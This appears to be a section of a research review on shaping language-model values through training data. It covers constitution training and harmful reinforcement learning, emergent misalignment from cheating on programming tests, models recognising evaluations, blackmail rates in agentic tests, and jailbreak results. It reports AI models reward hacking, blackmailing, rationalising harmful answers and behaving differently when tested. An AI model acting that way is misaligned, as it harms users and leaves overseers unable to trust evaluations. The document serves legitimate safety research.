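Reinforcement learning can also work directly against good values. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They first used documents, chats and reinforcement learning to teach the model a five-rule constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

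After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8 to 82 percent. The model trained on the constitution had reached 60 percent by then, and it caught up with the original by step 120. It still reached 65 percent when the team also rewarded it for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about equally well, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

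The constitution did affect how the model reasoned. Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34 percent of its harmful answers. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference here, unlike in Li and colleagues' results.

The constitution also hadn't made the model a safer agent before the harmful training. In tests like Anthropic's, two of the three versions misbehaved somewhat more often than the original model, and the third misbehaved about as often. The constitution's five rules, which included liking certain cheeses and favouring America, gave much less guidance than Claude's constitution does. Still, training a model on a constitution evidently doesn't always make it less likely to misbehave as an agent.

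Jose and Stastny tried to use training documents to limit the emergent misalignment that can result when models learn to cheat on programming tests. This misalignment may arise because models associate cheating with being bad, so they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents claiming that cheating helps developers find and fix flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 over four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 over five runs). A short instruction that cheating was acceptable, given during reinforcement learning, did prevent the wider misalignment.

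Documents worked better when they linked cheating to particular ethical views with no obvious connection to it. The model adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add associations more easily than override existing ones. This is a problem for documents about well-behaved AI, which are supposed to override the association between AI and treachery. Anthropic's results suggest that they can do so to some extent, at least when later training doesn't reward bad behaviour.

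### Could the models be recognising the tests?

Some of these gains, like those in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, may come from models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI says such awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Safety training may make models more aware that they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests seemed to come mostly from its alignment fine-tuning. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one of its experiments, removing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less.

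A simple calculation shows how much recognition it would take to explain Anthropic's main result. Suppose that a model never blackmails when it recognises a test, and does so at a rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

measured blackmail rate = (1 − r) × u

If the model without documents recognised none of the tests, u is 65 percent. For recognition alone to lower the measured rate to 19 percent, the model with documents would have to recognise about 71 percent of the tests. Hobbhahn reports that signs of awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model with more reinforcement learning. Recognising 20.6 percent of the tests would lower the blackmail rate only to about 52 percent. To explain the whole drop, recognition would therefore have to be far more common than the signs of it in that experimental model, although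 models may also recognise tests without saying so in writing.

The risk is greater for some documents than for others. OpenAI's documents include accounts of AI safety experiments, and Li and colleagues' documents discuss the fear of being shut down, which is the theme of their test. Anthropic's stories are less similar to the blackmail scenario, and its models finished pretraining before Anthropic published that scenario, so they can't have memorised it.

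Training a model on certain documents can also make tests of it more reliable. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes documents that teach a model to help evaluators form an accurate picture of it. In most of the reported comparisons, these documents closed 70 to 100 percent of the gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment. Researchers could use such documents to train both models that had seen accounts of good AI and models that hadn't, then check whether the difference in blackmail remains.

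Researchers could also use tests that resemble ordinary use more closely. On OpenAI's deception test, which continues real ChatGPT conversations, the models trained on text about good or bad AI did not differ substantially from each other or from the model trained on neither.

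## Whether the stage of training matters or only the amount of safety data

A model with safety-focused pretraining data has usually seen far more safety text than the model it outperforms, so its advantage may come from the amount of that text rather than from seeing it early. For instance, the comments that Minder and colleagues insert into web pages total 2.7 billion tokens, about 36 times as many as all the replies in their post-training chats. A developer can train an existing base model on the safety text if only the amount matters, but may have to pretrain a new model if the stage matters too.

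### What a matched test would hold fixed

A fair test of timing should compare models with equal amounts of safety text, equal post-training and equal ability, as described earlier. It should also use the same documents, repeated the same number of times, and vary only the stage of training at which they appear.

The same document can affect a model differently depending on when it appears in pretraining, because training changes the parameters in large steps for most of pretraining and in ever smaller steps at the end. Models also tend to forget older material, so a test given right after pretraining favours documents that appeared late. The tests should therefore come after post-training, and ideally after some further fine-tuning as well.

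The ideal experiment would compare models given safety text only at the start of pretraining, throughout it, and only at the end. None of the experiments below tests the start-only schedule, because their "early" models keep getting safety text until pretraining ends.

### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, using the rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons and harmfulness tags from Maini and colleagues. They introduced this safety material at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, or after 60 percent, and gave one model none of it. Before introducing it, they trained the models only on text that a filter had rated safe. The model given no safety material was therefore trained entirely on filtered text, which differs from standard pretraining.

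The team tested each model with ordinary decoding and with SafeBeam, which uses the tag to drop risky continuations. The paper plots the attack success rates without giving exact figures, so the table lists only the starting points with the lowest rates.

| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
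| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Under attack by GCG | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it meets safety material, because otherwise it may pick up shallow rules that later training easily removes. They think SafeBeam works better with an early start because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. These explanations fit the first three rows of the table but not the last, where an early start was worse with SafeBeam and made no clear difference without it.

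The bigger difficulty is that the starting point also fixes the amount. A model that starts after a fraction f of pretraining gets

safety data = (1 − f) × the amount in the model that starts at 0

so the four models got roughly 100, 80, 40 and 0 percent of the full amount. If more safety data were always better, the model that started at 0 would always be the safest. With SafeBeam it usually was, so most of those results fit an explanation based on amount just as well as one based on timing.

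With ordinary decoding, the model with the most safety data was not the safest, and Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters "beyond total quantity". Their results count against the simplest rival explanation, that more safety data always makes a model safer. But the best amount may be less than the maximum, regardless of when the model sees the data. Training a model on 40 percent of the safety text, spread evenly from the first token, would help to settle this. If it did as well as the model whose safety data started after 60 percent of pretraining, the delay would not explain the second model's safety. Each starting point also appears to have been tested with only one pretraining run.

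The experiment doesn't test the onion picture either, because the models that started on safety data late had trained only on filtered text until then and had little to unlearn.

### Recognising harmful text

Sam and colleagues trained their classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text on 500 web pages of each kind, using each model's activations at the last token of the page. Introducing safety data early made the pages easier to tell apart, but only slightly without tags. The difference remained after instruction tuning, and all the models separated the pages better in their final layer than in the first or middle one.

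Yet the models that separated the pages most cleanly weren't the safest with ordinary decoding. Evidently, a model can identify harmful text and still generate it. SafeBeam makes the output depend on that identification, which may be why it benefited more from an early start. Starting earlier also means training on more tagged text, so the amount could explain even the cleaner separation.

With ordinary decoding, models that started on safety data early were slightly more willing to help with harmless requests. They refused slightly more often with SafeBeam, although more of their remaining answers were useful. Minder and colleagues provide further evidence that safety text in pretraining isn't what makes a model over-refuse. SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of their harmless requests, but the figure fell to 17.3 percent when they applied their own post-training to its base model, which had seen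 the same refusals and moral lessons in pretraining. The change of post-training also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2 percent for the model with the earliest start, 36.7 and 35.6 percent for those with later starts, and 36.1 percent for the filtered model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7 percent and the filtered model 6.0 percent. The rewritten pages may have restored facts that the filter had removed.

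### Tags in pretraining and tags in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues compared introducing the harmfulness tag in pretraining with introducing it only in instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8 percent for the model trained with the tag in pretraining and about 30 percent for the other. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning can't remove unsafe behaviour acquired in pretraining.

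The comparison is much less direct than it sounds, because the 8 percent rate appears to come from the full recipe, which also includes the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Without the tag and SafeBeam, that recipe already reduced the rate to 20 or 23 percent, so most of the 22-point difference between the two models may have nothing to do with when the tag was introduced in training.

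A fairer comparison is how much the tag improved each kind of model. Adding it in pretraining, together with SafeBeam, lowered the rate by 12 to 15 points, while adding it in instruction tuning lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8 to 30. The improvement from pretraining was a few points larger, but it took far more tagged text. The model with tags in pretraining was also trained on some in instruction tuning, where a tenth of the completions from one safety dataset carried the tag. The extra tagged text, or chance, could explain a difference this small.

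### Accounts of well-behaved AI, added late

Tice and colleagues added accounts of well-behaved AI at three stages of training. All the models were first trained on ordinary web text, which includes stories about villainous computers, so this is a better test of whether accounts of good behavior can still work after a model has seen bad examples.

| When the model read the documents | Synthetic tokens | Share of the training text at that stage |
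|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | About 1% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | About 1% |
| A final billion tokens after midtraining | 500 million | Half |

After identical post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model that saw them only in the final billion tokens. Both rates are higher than the 9 percent given earlier, which was measured with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A 2-point difference between single runs is almost no evidence that starting early helps. If the difference is real, it could come just as easily from the larger number of documents as from the early start.

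The comparison with midtraining is more revealing, because the model trained on documents throughout and the model trained on them only in midtraining had the same synthetic midtraining data. They differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens of documents that the first was trained on earlier. The base models improved more when the documents came only in midtraining, which suggests that the earlier documents didn't help. Tice and colleagues don't have an explanation for why a tenth of the data worked about as well.

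The smaller collection may already have been large enough. Half a billion tokens is nearly 190,000 for each of the 2,671 questions the documents covered, if the team divided them evenly. Once a model has trained on that much text about a question, more may add little at any stage. If so, neither timing nor amount mattered much over the range the team tried.

Amount alone can't explain the results for accounts of badly behaved AI, because the late stage of training had more influence. The base model became more misaligned when these accounts came only late in training than when eleven times as many were spread over the whole of training, and some of the harm lasted through post-training.

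Tice and colleagues offer one argument for training on accounts of well-behaved AI that doesn't depend on the final scores. A model might form a bad goal early in post-training and then pretend to be aligned in order to keep it. This could be less likely if the model already expects AI to behave well. But the model needs that expectation only by the start of post-training, and documents added in midtraining are enough to produce it.

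### The same comments, spread out or at the end

Minder and colleagues came closest to a matched test by holding the amount of safety data fixed. They inserted first-person comments, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another had standard pretraining until the last stage, when the team brought back all the annotated documents and trained it to predict only the comments. Both models learned to predict the same tokens, but at different times.

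The team used two tests of values. In the first, the model chooses among four actions, only one of which follows the constitution. This test includes a subset of 217 hard questions. The second uses dilemmas that don't come from the constitution. For example, an AI discovers that somebody has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report it or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The table shows how many percentage points better the model with comments throughout did than two other models, at two scales.

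| Test and comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, against comments at the end | About 4 | 19 |
| Dilemmas, against standard pretraining | About 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, against comments at the end | About 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions, against standard pretraining | About 6 | 18 |

On the dilemmas, the larger model with comments at the end did no better than the one with no comments. The model that scored 19 points higher had learned from the same number of comments, so the amount can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that the stage of training matters.

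For jailbreaks, the result was the opposite. The team tested the models on eight sets of harmful requests, some plain and some with a jailbreak attack. All the models trained with comments complied less often than those trained without them, but the model with comments at the end was as safe as, or slightly safer than, the one with comments throughout. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent practice in judging harmful text strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

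A third model's training data included the comments throughout and repeated them at the end. This model was one of the two best on both tests of values, and it did better on jailbreaks than the model trained without the repeat. The recipe is sensible, but it uses the comments twice, so its results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

### How far the matched result goes

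The paper's subtitle, "Alignment from token zero", is a little misleading as a description of the better model. The comments in that model's training data were spread over the whole of pretraining, with only about a tenth of them in the first tenth. The experiment compares spreading the comments out with concentrating them at the end. The benefit may come from starting early, from mixing the comments with many kinds of text over a long time, or from using most of them while the training steps were still large. In the final stage, the step size fell steadily to zero, so on average it was about half what it had been before.

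The final stage with comments also needed about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the standard one, because each annotated document took up a whole training window. The team attributes this to its own implementation. More training should, if anything, have helped the late model, but a late stage that packed the documents normally and kept the steps large would have been a better comparison.

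The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The team had a language model rewrite the replies in 300,000 post-training chats so that they expressed the same values and cited the constitution, as the comments do. When post-trained on the original replies, the model with comments throughout benefited hardly more on the dilemmas than the standard model. A developer who adds such comments but then uses ordinary chats might therefore gain very little on such dilemmas. Minder and colleagues call this problem persona binding, meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to the character that wrote the comments.

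When the team varied the share of safety chats in post-training from 0 to 60 percent, the models with comments throughout still did better on both tests of values. Compliance with harmful requests fell sharply once post-training included any safety chats, but hardly fell further above 5 percent. Even the mixture with the most safety chats had only 61 million tokens of replies in total, so the experiment doesn't show what billions of tokens of safety chats would do.

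The dilemma results also call for some caution. The team compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options, rather than having them write answers. When it audited the labels that mark options as risky, it found only 43 percent clearly correct and 17 percent plainly wrong. It used only dilemmas with correct labels, but the order of the models stayed the same with the others included. One result went against the general improvement, as the standard model made the fewest misaligned choices in dilemmas about accepting correction from humans.

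The increase from about 4 to 19 points may mean that small experiments underestimate the value of spreading safety data out, as Minder and colleagues argue. But they tested only two scales, which is too few to establish a trend, and the scales differ in both model size and amount of text. They also did only one run for each kind of model at each scale, so a single lucky run at the larger scale could have produced a similar increase.

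This result is also hard to reconcile with that of Tice's team, whose late documents worked almost as well on similar questions. The most likely reason is that those documents describe an AI facing the same sort of choice as in the test. Brief training on such closely related text may be enough to change the model's answers. Comments on ordinary web pages are much less similar to the test, and a model may need to see them in many different contexts before it applies the values elsewhere. Nobody has tried both kinds of text on the same schedules.

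### What lasts after further training

If early data produces deeper habits, its effect should be clearest after further training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. All the models then did worse on the tests of values, but the two with comments throughout still scored higher than the others.

However, comments throughout pretraining did not clearly protect refusals. Every model complied with about 2 percent of the plain requests from JailbreakBench before the chemistry training, and with 20 to 60 percent afterwards. Maini's team found that its safety data did limit this kind of damage, possibly because the data included thousands of refusals, whereas the comments judge a text without declining a request.

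When Minder's team mixed 3,000 of the original safety chats into the chemistry data, the rate for every model went back to about 2 percent. This small amount of safety data during fine-tuning did more to preserve refusals than billions of tokens earlier in training. Developers who control the fine-tuning should include such data, but those who release open models can't make others do so.

### Documents and chats about animals

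*Alignment midtraining for animals* compares training on documents with training on chats, but its documents supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, to show compassion for animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary post-training does little to address it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. One copy was trained on about 2,500 reports and similar documents, and the other on about as many questions with compassionate answers. The documents were longer, and the model learned only from the answers in the chats, so the documents provided 5.12 million relevant tokens and the chats 0.19 million.

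The scores come from 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by a language model.

| Further training on ordinary chats | Documents | Chats about animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The researchers acknowledge that the huge initial lead could come from the format or from the extra tokens. Either way, 27 times as much text gave no advantage once other training followed. The effects of Tice's documents did survive later training. The researchers suggest that this is because those models were trained on the documents before any post-training, whereas their own model had already been post-trained. Anthropic's more even comparison, described earlier, favoured documents only slightly on questions about values.

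Another of their experiments shows that a test matching only the number of tokens could still be unfair. They had three language models write documents from identical templates and trained a model on each set. The score was 46.7 percent with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 percent with those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent with those by Grok-4-Fast. Minder's team likewise found that adding synthetic text is not enough by itself. When they replaced their comments with short summaries of the documents, a small model was about as bad at following the constitution as one trained with no comments.

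### What an early start costs

Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, the midtraining stage accounts for about 1,800 of those hours, and adding a final billion tokens takes fewer than 40. At the same hourly price as the full runs, that would cost less than $100. A team with an existing base model could try hundreds of document collections for the price of training one new model.

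Adding the documents late lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53 to 47 percent, while adding them throughout training lowered it only to 51. On school science, adding them late did less damage than adding them throughout, so the choice of stage seems to affect which abilities suffer.

Starting late saves a smaller share of the total compute when the safety text itself takes a lot of compute to produce. Minder's larger model took about 6,300 processor-hours to pretrain, and the late stage took 1,900, much of it wasted on padding. Writing the comments took another 13,000 processor-hours, whichever stage used them. For a model ten times the size trained on the same corpus, pretraining would take roughly ten times as many processor-hours while writing the comments would take the same number, so starting late would again save a large share of the total.

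For a developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway, adding 1 percent more text raises the cost of the run by about 1 percent, which is a small expense even for an uncertain benefit. The main risk is committing to documents before anyone knows whether they work, since correcting a mistake could require another full run. Testing documents at the end of an existing model's training is a cheaper way to choose them for the next corpus, but it can miss useful ones. A team that had tested Minder's comments this way would have seen no improvement on the dilemmas and might have discarded them.
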